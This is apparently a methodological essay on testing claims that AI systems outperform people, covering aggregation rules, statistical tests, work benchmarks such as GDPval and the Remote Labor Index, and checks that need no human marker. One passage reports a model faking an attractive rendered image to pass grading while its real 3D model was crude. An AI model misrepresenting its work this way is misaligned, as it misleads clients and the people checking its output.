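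Sometimes another model takes over from the one being tested. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model had taken over. If Fable had averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, its average over all 122 could have been anywhere from about 46% to 54%.

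The tester can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand whether the fallback is part of the system. If customers get it too, all 122 results should count. If the claim is about Fable alone, the nine tasks should count as unfinished and score zero.

### Comparing the cost with human pay

Astra's 99.9% run in the Provider Adapter cost about $342 per game, about 27 times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid people per attempt before bonuses.

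That overstates the difference somewhat, because Astra completed nearly every game and people often didn't. At the 42% completion rate in the recordings of the public games, each completed game would cost about $35 in human pay, including the $5 bonus, and Astra would be roughly ten times as expensive. This estimate is rough because it combines the human completion rate on public games with Astra's cost on private ones. It also leaves out the cost of recruiting people and running the testing centre.

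ARC Prize also compares costs using the electricity that would power a human brain. At 20 watts and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents. This makes people look very cheap, but it compares a person's energy use with a model's retail price, which also helps cover chips, buildings and staff. To test a claim about cost, a tester should compare what a customer would pay for the person and for the model.

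Reducing a model's reasoning can make a test more expensive. On the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning set to "none" and $26,098 at maximum effort, probably because a model that hasn't understood a game makes more moves, and the tester pays to process the game's history again with each move.

Prices are also likely to fall. If they fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, Astra's run would cost about $21 per game after two years, less than the $35 in human pay for a completed game. AI may already be much cheaper than people for expert work. In TasteVal, which tests judgement about AI research, a human run cost about 32 times as much as a run by Opus 5.5. A system with both cost patterns could outperform people in both domains, but it would fail on the games if the claim said "for no more than people are paid".

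## Combine the domains into one verdict

Once the tests are over, the tester has a score for the system and a human baseline in every domain, and still needs a rule that turns them into one answer. The same scores can confirm or refute a claim depending on the rule. In this invented example, the median professional scores 60 in each of five domains:

| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
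| Mathematics | 95 | 66 |
| Software repair | 90 | 67 |
| Contract drafting | 85 | 66 |
| Negotiation | 70 | 65 |
| Unfamiliar board game | 35 | 66 |
| **Average lead** | **+15** | **+6** |
| **Smallest lead** | **−25** | **+5** |
| **Domains won** | **4 of 5** | **5 of 5** |

Both systems outperform the professionals on average, and A looks much better than B. B passes and A fails badly on the minimum, which counts only a system's weakest domain. A wins 80% of the domains, which is enough to support a claim about most domains but not about nine in ten. A's lead shrinks from 15 points to zero in a weighted average that gives the board game half the weight and splits the rest equally among the other domains.

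An average suits a claim about total output, where extra success in one area makes up for failure in another. It can't support a claim about every domain, because a system that excels at mathematics may still lose at a board game.

Averaging also assumes that a point is worth the same in every domain, which can mislead. Researchers who test AI on Atari video games use a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human baseline scores 100%. *Agent57* (2020) compares several learning programs on 57 games. MuZero averaged about 5,662% and the paper's own program, Agent57, averaged about 4,766%, but MuZero beat the human baseline in only 51 games, while Agent57 did so in all 57.

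A few very high scores can dominate such an average, since a score of 57,000% in one of the 57 games adds 1,000 percentage points to it. In Skiing, the human baseline was so close to the best possible score that perfect play would earn only about 108%. Agent57 passed the baseline in 51 games within 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion to pass it in Skiing, the last game, and doing so barely changed its average. *GDI* (2021) points out that the baseline is far below the best human players, so passing it in all 57 games doesn't show that a program beats them.

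Some rules fall between the average and the minimum. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the simple average that Hendrycks and colleagues use and proposes a range of averages that penalise weak domains more heavily. On Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domain scores, GPT-5 gets 58% by the ordinary average (one point above the total they report), 16% by the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, and 0% by the stricter harmonic mean. Fourati combines the whole range of averages into a single score of 24%.

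The 16% depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and the geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. Replacing it with 1% would have given about 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, but that is weak support, because there is no reason to expect two such different measures to agree.

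These averages are more useful for tracking progress than for reaching a verdict. Fourati simulates a model that scores 30% for storing memories and otherwise matches GPT-5. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%, drawing attention to the most serious gap. The minimum is less informative about progress because it changes only when the weakest domain does, but it suits a verdict on a claim about every domain, since that claim depends on the weakest one.

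### Test a claim about every domain

The smallest lead in the table could be partly luck, so the tester needs a statistical version of the minimum rule. The standard one is the intersection–union test, which *Familial inference* (2022) traces to a 1982 paper by Berger. The null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the system fails to outperform people in at least one domain. The tester runs a separate test in each domain and rejects the null hypothesis only if every test shows a reliable lead. If the claim requires a lead of five points, each test should check whether the lead exceeds that amount.

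People who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter. With ten independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The intersection–union test doesn't need this correction, because every test must succeed to confirm the claim. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains that the tester has only one opportunity to wrongly reject the null hypothesis.

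Suppose the system clearly wins nine domains and exactly ties in the tenth. The claim is false, and the tester will wrongly confirm it only if the test in the tied domain gives a false positive, which happens 5% of the time. If the system ties in two domains, both tests must give false positives. If the tests are independent, the chance of this is 0.05², or 0.25%, which is why *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) calls the method conservative.

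Requiring every domain to pass lowers power, the chance of confirming a claim that is true. If the system is better in all ten domains and each test has 90% power, all ten tests succeed together only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. To raise that to 90%, each test needs about 99% power. For a five-point lead over the human mean, with the spread of scores assumed earlier, this means testing about 73 people in each domain instead of about 42. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) makes the same point about commercial experiments: when every measure has to pass, the adjustment needed is to the power of each test.

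These figures assume independent tests. If the same people take all ten, an unusually strong sample will make the system look worse on every test. The system will therefore tend to pass or fail the tests together, which usually raises the joint power above 35%, though never above 90%.

The paper on p-hacking mentions another remedy, accepting a higher false-alarm rate in each domain. This would be a poor choice for testing AI. With a 20% rate, a system that clearly won nine domains and tied with humans in the tenth would pass one time in five. Language models often have roughly this kind of uneven profile.

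A sceptic who wants to refute the claim needs to correct for multiple tests, because she succeeds if the system loses in any one of ten domains, and each test could show a loss by chance. If the system exactly matches humans in every domain and she tests each at the 5% significance level, she has about a 40% chance of finding a loss that isn't real. Testing each domain at the 0.5% level keeps that chance to 5% or less.

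A claim that the system beats humans in at least nine of ten domains falls in between. If the system leads in eight domains and ties in the other two, a false positive in either tie would confirm the claim, so each test should use a 2.5% threshold. This stricter threshold offsets part of the benefit of allowing an exception. With the samples that gave each test 90% power at the 5% threshold, the chance of confirming a true claim rises only from 35% when all ten domains are required to about 48%.

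### Generalise from the tested domains

Winning ten domains might be evidence about the domains that nobody tested. Suppose there is a large set of domains and the system would lose a share q of them. If the tester draws n at random, the chance that the system wins them all is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sweep is the one that makes this chance 5%:

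q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten domains, this gives about 26%. A system could win all ten and still lose a quarter of the domains in the larger set. The bound drops below 5% only at 59 domains, and a single loss raises it considerably:

| Domains drawn | Upper bound with no losses | Upper bound with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 93 | 3% | 5% |

The calculation treats each win or loss as known for certain, so errors in the individual domains add to the uncertainty.

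The 26% limit also assumes a random sample of domains, and the usual lists aren't random. Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues each chose ten domains to cover human thinking. Neither group drew them from a larger list of mental abilities, and no such list exists. Testers also favour domains that already have good benchmarks, and developers have often spent years improving their systems on those benchmarks. The untested domains are therefore probably harder for the system, and the true share of losses could exceed 26%.

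Dividing the domains more finely doesn't help much. Splitting memory into 20 subtests gives 20 results, but they are likely to resemble one another, which makes them a poor sample. The bound works best for occupations, where the tester can draw at random from a database such as O*NET.

If the claim covers only ten named domains, the tester doesn't need the bound. The intersection–union test is enough, but the verdict applies only to those ten.

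### How many people would pass?

Hardly anyone is good at everything. If ten abilities were independent, the chance of being above the median in all of them would be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten.

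In *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults*, Iverson and Karr (2021) analysed data from 730 adults in the United States who had taken five tests of memory, speed, attention and mental flexibility. The adults had reported none of a list of neurological, psychiatric and developmental conditions.

| Level reached on all five tests | People who reached it | Expected if the abilities were independent |
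|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 11.9% | 3.1% |
| 84th percentile | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 95th percentile | None | 0.00003% |

Because scores on the five tests are correlated, nearly four times as many people reach the median on all of them as would if the scores were independent, but such people are still unusual. Among the 73 people with the best vocabulary and reading scores, 71% fell below the median on at least one of the five tests.

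These results affect how to interpret a system's failure. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system with one well-educated adult, and explicitly not with the combined knowledge and skills of all such adults. But it is uncommon for an adult to reach the typical level in every domain, so most well-educated people would also fail a standard that requires this. It may still be a good standard for a machine, but it doesn't test whether the machine is as intelligent as an ordinary person.

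A system can be better all round than any individual without being unbeatable in any domain. Suppose a system scores at the 90th percentile in ten independent abilities. Only about one person in ten billion would reach that level in all ten, so the system would probably be more evenly capable than anyone alive. Yet about 65% of people would beat it in at least one domain. Real abilities are correlated, so the figures would be less extreme, but a system could still be a better all-rounder than any human while losing to millions of people in every domain.

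Only the claim that nobody can beat the system at anything requires a comparison with the best person in each domain. If the claim is about individuals, evaluators should compare the system with one person at a time across all the domains, and state how many domains a person has to win to count as beating the system.

### DeepMind's profiles and the Kardashev-style scale

Burnell and colleagues keep the domains separate and describe three patterns that a system's ten percentiles might form:

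- A system below the human median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
- A system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range.

This is better than a single total because readers can see where the system is weak, but the descriptions are a little misleading. The first pattern also fits most people, about 10 in 11 if abilities have a correlation of 0.5. The description of the third slightly overstates the machine's ability. If abilities were independent, nearly 10% of people would beat such a system in at least one faculty. Burnell and colleagues ask for the uncertainty of every estimate to be reported, and for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from the third pattern, but they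 give no rule for deciding whether all ten leads are real. The intersection–union test could serve as that rule.

A more formal rule comes from Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*. The original Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by the energy they can extract. Chojecki's scale ranks AI systems from fixed automation up to superintelligence, and its top level includes a test of margin and coverage. The tester groups tasks into families and calculates a margin for each:

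margin = (system's average − experts' average) / standard error of the difference

The system wins a family if the margin is at least 2. Coverage is the share of families it wins, and it has to be at least 95%.

The rule also requires a margin of at least 2 in every family, which would make the coverage 100%. Chojecki admits this and keeps the 95% "as a reminder". But a system that wins 19 families out of 20 passes the 95% condition and fails the one that covers every family. In the paper's proof that a sufficiently fast self-improving system will become superintelligent, the conclusion of the step about margins is only that 95% of families reach the required level. A tester who uses the rule should keep only one of the two conditions.

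Another problem is that the margin measures how certain the lead is, not how large it is. Suppose the system leads by one point out of 100 and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 2 and the margin is 0.5, so the system fails. With 1,600 tasks, the standard error is 0.5 and the margin is 2, so the same trivial lead passes. Chojecki also allows families of only five tasks, where a system exactly as good as the experts would pass about 6% of the time if the differences follow a bell curve, compared with about 2% in a large family. The rule needs a minimum lead in points as well as a minimum margin.

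The comparison group could also be a problem. Chojecki wants teams of experts but allows "best-in-class automated baselines" instead. Beating one of those baselines shows that a system exceeds people only if the baseline is already known to exceed them. The top level has other conditions, including low cost and accelerating self-improvement, so a system could outperform every expert team and still not qualify.

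### Epoch's single number

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) condenses a model's results into one number. According to Epoch AI, it draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model gets a higher score for doing well on harder ones. The method resembles item-response theory, except that it estimates the difficulty of whole benchmarks and not of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe it with a single equation:

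score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the capability of model m, and D is the difficulty of benchmark b. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results.

Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and the original GPT-4's at 1.60. On WinoGrande, an older benchmark where they set the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1, the equation predicts scores of 93% for GPT-5 and 83% for GPT-4. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, it predicts 65% and 3%. Easy and hard benchmarks can therefore contribute to the same scale, and researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the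 possible combinations.

That makes the index useful for following AI progress over several years, but it can't show whether a model exceeds people. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that Epoch AI sets the scale by two models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. No human score is fixed on it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, because having no link to anything outside the benchmarks lets the index combine many of them but makes it harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues found a strong relationship between their capability scores and METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85. A tester could use it to translate an index value into hours of human work, but the result would be subject to the same problems as METR's human times.

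Adding people to the scale would create a deeper problem for the across-the-board claim, because the equation predicts that a higher capability means a higher score on every benchmark. If a model ranked above a person, the equation would predict that it beats her on all of them, but whether it does is what the tester is supposed to find out. The equation doesn't fit a model that is ahead of her on GPQA's science questions and behind her on ARC-AGI puzzles.

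Even among models, a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They warn that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

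Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which help with a domain-by-domain comparison. It also shows the score that a model with a given index value should get on each benchmark. A tester shouldn't use these expected scores to fill gaps in the comparison, because they leave out the unusual weaknesses it is meant to find.

### Look for the weakest domain

Random sampling often misses rare weaknesses. If a system loses in 1% of domains, a random sample of 59 domains has about a 55% chance of including none of them. Testers challenging a claim about every domain should therefore also search for weaknesses deliberately, using what they know about the system's past mistakes. Burnell and colleagues recommend including tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

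A deliberate search for losses will also turn up false ones. If critics try 200 kinds of task on a system that performs exactly as well as people on all of them, about ten will look like losses at the 5% level. Critics should treat these as candidates, write new items for each and test the system again alongside a new group of people. An average of about 0.5 false losses would survive this retest, so a final round with a stricter threshold is sensible. If nobody finds a loss, the report should state how many people searched, for how long and with what access to the system, because a short search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that no loss exists.

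Only a loss over a whole domain refutes the claim, however unimportant the domain is, so a single trivial failure does not. Most of the argument will therefore be about what counts as a domain. A critic who finds that a system miscounts the letters in certain words could call "counting letters in those words" a domain, and could define a new domain for every other mistake in the same way.

The tester can prevent this by registering an admission rule before the search begins. The rule might require that people have some use for the skill outside the test, that somebody can write at least 40 varied items, and that the definition doesn't mention what the machine gets wrong. It could admit "counting things in text" but would exclude "counting letters in the words this model gets wrong". If the system loses an admitted domain, its supporters may switch to a claim about 95% of domains, but that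 new claim needs its own test.

How much a weakness matters is a separate question from whether it refutes the claim. Fourati compares a mind to an engineered system whose weakest component limits the whole. The comparison seems right for some weaknesses and wrong for others. A system that can't count letters may still be an excellent lawyer, but one that can't remember anything from last week would struggle with a year-long case unless it kept good notes.

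A tester can use long tasks that combine many abilities to measure whether a weakness in one domain affects real work. If a system with poor memory outperforms lawyers over a year-long case, its memory was evidently good enough for that case, though it would still lose the memory domain. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties will leave a system unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. A tester can check this by looking for such a task, and finding one would be much stronger evidence against a claim of general superiority than another example of the system miscounting words.

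## Look for evidence outside the benchmarks

A year-long legal case requires memory, judgement and dealing with other people all at once, and scores in separate domains can't show how a system would cope with that combination. Most tests also depend on somebody being able to mark the answers, which becomes doubtful once a system knows more than its examiners. Testers therefore also need results from real work, and results that are valid even when no human knows the right answer.

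### Work for employers and clients

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals on finished pieces of work. It uses 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. One task is to prepare a quote for a medical-equipment customer. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's without being told which is which.

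On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, the best of the seven models in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro was winning 60% and tying 14%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

Adding wins and ties makes a model look slightly better than it is. If a second professional of equal skill also tied 14% of the time, she would win 43% and lose 43%, so her combined figure would be 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro's combined figure of 74% is still well above that. On these tasks, graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred an experienced professional's.

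The graders were not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. They also agreed with one another only 71% of the time. For newer models, the company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, but Brand and Burnham note that this version compares models only with one another. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 needed 60, which gives some indication of their efficiency but doesn't show whether either beats a professional.

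Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it from 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on Upwork. They include animated advertisements, floor plans and 3D models of jewellery. The projects took the professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

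The best system passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the testers had finished. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the untested projects.

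Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no confidence intervals. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5's score runs from about 12% to 21%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore probably real, but some of the rise in scores since 2025 comes from changes to the harness. The first systems had one hour per project, while the newer ones have up to 24 hours, more software, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

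A score of 15.8% is a long way from outperforming freelancers, though perhaps not as far as it looks. The human score is 100% by definition, because the professional's own work sets the standard. Nobody hired a second freelancer to do the same projects, but a second freelancer would surely fail to match the first on some of them, especially since the first freelancers chose which past work to submit. RLI measures how often AI can replace a particular piece of good work. It can't show where AI ranks among freelancers until somebody measures how often a second freelancer would succeed.

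Cost also matters if the claim includes a price limit. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the human work.

### Unpublished research questions

GDPval and RLI both start with a clear request, but researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests this with what it calls a shadow evaluation. An AI agent gets the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and members of the paper's team then review the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

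They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was built for. An agent running Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to graphics processors and the web.

The agents did all of the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments, with no human help beyond a fix to the harness. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the reviewers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

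Based on the logs, the main problem appears to have been the agents' poor judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When an AI reviewer criticised the research design, they added caveats to the text instead of changing the design. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness went wrong in much the same ways.

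This is good evidence about what agents could do in mid-2026, but it comes from five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. No human researchers were tested under the same conditions. The original teams took months, and a competent researcher with six days might also have produced a paper that deserved rejection. The result counts against the claim that these agents can replace a research team, but it doesn't show that they are worse than people working to the same deadline.

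Sending AI-written papers to ordinary blind review would remove the reviewers' bias, but acceptance would depend heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances.

### What these tests measure

| Test | Work | Human time | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
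| GDPval | Mostly documents and analysis | 7 hours on average | Experts in the occupation | GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% (February 2026) |
| RLI | Freelance projects, many of them visual | 28.9 hours on average | Trained evaluators | Fable 5 passed 15.8% (summer 2026) |
| Shadow evaluation | Two open research questions | Months | Members of the original teams | Both papers rejected (August 2026) |

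Whether any of these tests shows that AI can do professional work depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. GDPval measures how well a system produces a document once somebody else has worked out what the document should be. That is part of an account manager's job, but the manager also has to find out what the customer wants and may have to change the quote after a phone call.

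Patwardhan and colleagues tested one part of this gap by removing context from the requests, and the models did worse. People would probably do worse too, so a tester should give professionals the same shortened requests and compare how much each group's performance drops.

RLI has better validity for freelance work, because the projects are real and freelancers often do work from a written brief. But it leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a perfect score could still be worse than people at those. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on such tests wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. They expect people would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do.

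RLI also exposed a validity problem in METR's time horizon, which relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. That assumption holds for software, but on RLI the success rate doesn't fall as human time rises. Models fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly, but take only minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours. A long time horizon in software therefore can't support a claim about freelance work in general.

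The most direct way to check a test's validity is to see whether its scores predict performance outside the test. A tester could place several systems with different scores in the same kind of job for three months and have managers rate their work. If the systems with higher scores didn't do better work, the test would be measuring something other than the ability to do that job.

### Ng's test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test that is closer to a real job. Each candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work that the candidates don't know about in advance. For example, the judge might train a candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls while receiving feedback. The AI system passes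 if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Ng mainly objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly, once the questions are fixed. A judge who can invent any job avoids this problem, and can also test learning, conversation and response to criticism, which GDPval and RLI mostly omit. Ng's test also improves on Turing's. Imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the Turing test, but it wouldn't help them do a job such as running a call centre.

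Ng doesn't say how many jobs or judges a verdict would need, though, or how large a difference should count. A test with one judge and one job covers only one domain, and a judge who knows the system's weaknesses can make it fail. The pass mark is also human level, so a pass would support the claim that the system is AGI in Ng's sense, but not that it exceeds people.

A tester could fix most of this by drawing jobs at random from a database of occupations, registering the scoring rules, and keeping the content secret until the test begins. Several professionals would have to do each job under the same conditions, and the raters should not know which candidate did the work. But a system would have to get through 59 randomly drawn jobs without a loss before the tester could conclude that it probably loses in fewer than 5% of the jobs in the database. With ten professionals spending five days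 on each job, the human work alone would take 2,950 paid working days, or about 13 years for one person.

### When no human can mark the answer

In all of these tests, people decide whose work is better. Their judgments become unreliable if a system writes a contract that is better for reasons none of the lawyers grading it understand, because they may mark it down.

Using a second AI as the judge doesn't solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human verdicts. It was far too lenient on two newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people had passed 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while the actual 3D model was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see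 this, but an AI judge that can't use the software properly will miss it. The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparing them.

Some kinds of evidence don't require an examiner who knows the answer, although none of them covers every domain.

**Open problems.** Finding the factors of a large number can take years, but anyone can check them by multiplying. If a system solves a problem of this kind that people have tried and failed to solve, a checker can confirm the achievement without being as clever as the system. FrontierMath Erdős contains 68 conjectures of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two of them are real achievements. They don't show that Astra is better than mathematicians, who may have spent very little time on those two. A fair comparison would give mathematicians and the system the same new problems and the same time.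 This evidence is available in mathematics, parts of computer science, and engineering problems where a program can measure the result, but not for tasks such as writing a biography or raising a child, which have no quick check.

**Machine-checked proofs.** A program such as Lean can check a proof that is too long or too strange for any mathematician to follow. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms and definitions in the file. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended, but that is usually much easier than checking the proof themselves. For example, a valid proof about fluids could prove the wrong theorem if the statement left out the condition that the fluid has finite energy. Outside mathematics, this method works mainly for software and hardware whose requirements can be written in formal terms, and not for questions such as whether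 a divorce settlement is fair.

**Direct contests.** Contests such as chess can measure ability far above the human level because the rules decide who won, and nobody has to understand why a move was good. Winning ten games out of ten against the world champion would show, with 95% confidence, that the system's true win rate against her is above about 74%. That result would apply only to that opponent and those rules, so the tester should also invite players who specialise in finding the system's weaknesses. Negotiation, trading and attacks on computer networks can also be contests, but most work, such as nursing or architecture, has no opponent to beat. GDPval turns such work into a contest, but the winner then depends on a grader's opinion again.

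**Forecasts** test a system on questions whose answers don't exist yet, so contamination is nearly impossible. The Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, scores entrants' probabilities for future events once the outcomes are known. A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose a system forecasts an 80% chance of an event and a person forecasts 60%. If the event happens, the system scores 0.04 and the person 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.36.

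A good forecasting result on a few questions means little because luck has a large effect. Suppose every event has a true probability of 70%, the system always says 70% and the person always says 60%. The system is better, but a tester would need about 660 unrelated questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The system also has to forecast without seeing what people have predicted, or it may be copying the crowd. Forecasting tests judgement about elections, prices and other events that happen soon and can be clearly settled. It can't test judgement about what is right or beautiful, and predictions about 2080 would take too long to check.

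**Effects on people.** When work aims to change what people do, a tester can measure whether they do it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debating champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. They didn't need an examiner to decide which argument was better.

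That is strong evidence of an advantage in persuasion under the conditions of those experiments. It doesn't show that the arguments were true, or that the donors were glad a month later that they had given. Testers could assess teaching the same way, by measuring what pupils remember, and medicine by measuring whether patients recover. They can't use this approach when the effect takes decades, the experiment would be unethical, or the work has no measurable effect, as with most philosophy.

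### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result combines two of these kinds of evidence, an open problem and a machine-checked proof. The problem is whether, according to the equations, a smoothly flowing fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, so others can run the check. AGI Society adds that an unreleased internal model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra translated it into Lean.

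About two days after the announcement, nobody had independently verified the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not accepted it, and OpenAI said it wouldn't claim the money. By 22 September, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Their opinion and the Lean check make a serious error unlikely, though neither means the Institute has accepted the proof.

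The same mathematicians said they had learned very little from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field only after serious rewriting. A correct proof still counts as a success at proving theorems. But a mathematician's job also includes explaining results to other mathematicians, and this system did that badly.

The result is also hard to compare with what people could have done. According to International Business Times, about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work. Mathematicians were already close, and Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next famous prize problem to be solved. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster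 of New York University had solved a related problem. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that further rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The result shows that a very large group of agents can solve a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. It doesn't show how far ahead of mathematicians the system was, and its lead may have been a few months.

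In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors.

The number 722 therefore mixes results of very different reliability. A tester should separately count the manuscripts where Lean has accepted the proof and an outside expert has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, those where only Lean has checked the proof, and those that nobody outside OpenAI has checked. The total also doesn't show the success rate. Solving 722 problems out of 1,000 would be extraordinary, but solving 722 out of 100,000 would mean the model failed more than 99% of the time. The total doesn't show how hard the problems were either, and mathematicians may have left many of them unsolved because they weren't interesting.

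### Consistency checks

A tester can sometimes tell that a set of answers can't all be right, even when nobody knows the right answers and the tester knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a system gives a bridge a 30% chance of collapsing within ten years and a 20% chance of collapsing within 20. A bridge that collapses within ten years has also collapsed within 20, so the second figure shouldn't be lower than the first. At least one of them is wrong by five percentage points or more.

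The same idea works in other domains. A chess program should give a position the same value when the colours are swapped and the board is turned round. A medical system shouldn't change its diagnosis because the patient's symptoms are listed in a different order. The tester can easily generate thousands of pairs of equivalent cases and look for contradictions.

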